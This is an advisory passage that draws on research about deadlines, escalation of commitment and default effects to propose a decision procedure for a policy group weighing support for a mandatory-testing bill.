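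In a 2002 study, Dan Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch paid students to proofread three texts under different deadlines. Students with evenly spaced deadlines found the most errors, those who chose their own deadlines found fewer, and those with a single final deadline found the fewest. *Optimal Time-Inconsistent Beliefs* (Brunnermeier, Papakonstantinou and Parker, 2016) proposes that self-imposed deadlines help less because people underestimate how long their work will take. The policy group should therefore ask an outsider, such as its main funder, to hold it to its March 1 deadline.

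Research on people who keep spending on failing projects supports both writing down in advance which findings would change a plan and having someone who did not make the original decision review it. In 1976 Barry Staw asked business students to allocate research money within an imaginary company. Students whose own first choice had done badly gave the same division about $13 million of the next $20 million, while those who had inherited the bad choice gave it about $9 million. Itamar Simonson and Staw later found that people put less money into a losing course if they had first set a minimum result below which they would change it.

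Defaults strongly affect individuals' choices. Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea (2001) studied a US company that began enrolling new employees in its retirement plan unless they opted out, and participation rose from about half to 86%. No comparable test shows what happens when a group sets a default for its own strategy. A default could also encourage delay, because a member who prefers it can get it by prolonging the discussion. Naming one person to decide reduces that risk. The main support for doing so is the practice of the fast-deciding computer firms that Eisenhardt studied.

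The policy group could fit all of this on one page. Its director decides on March 1. If the director has not decided by then, the group endorses mandatory testing but no particular bill, which is what it would do today if it expected to learn nothing more. It withdraws its support if the final text overrides stronger state laws or gives the agency no power to replace a failing test. In September, someone who had no part in the decision reviews the decision.
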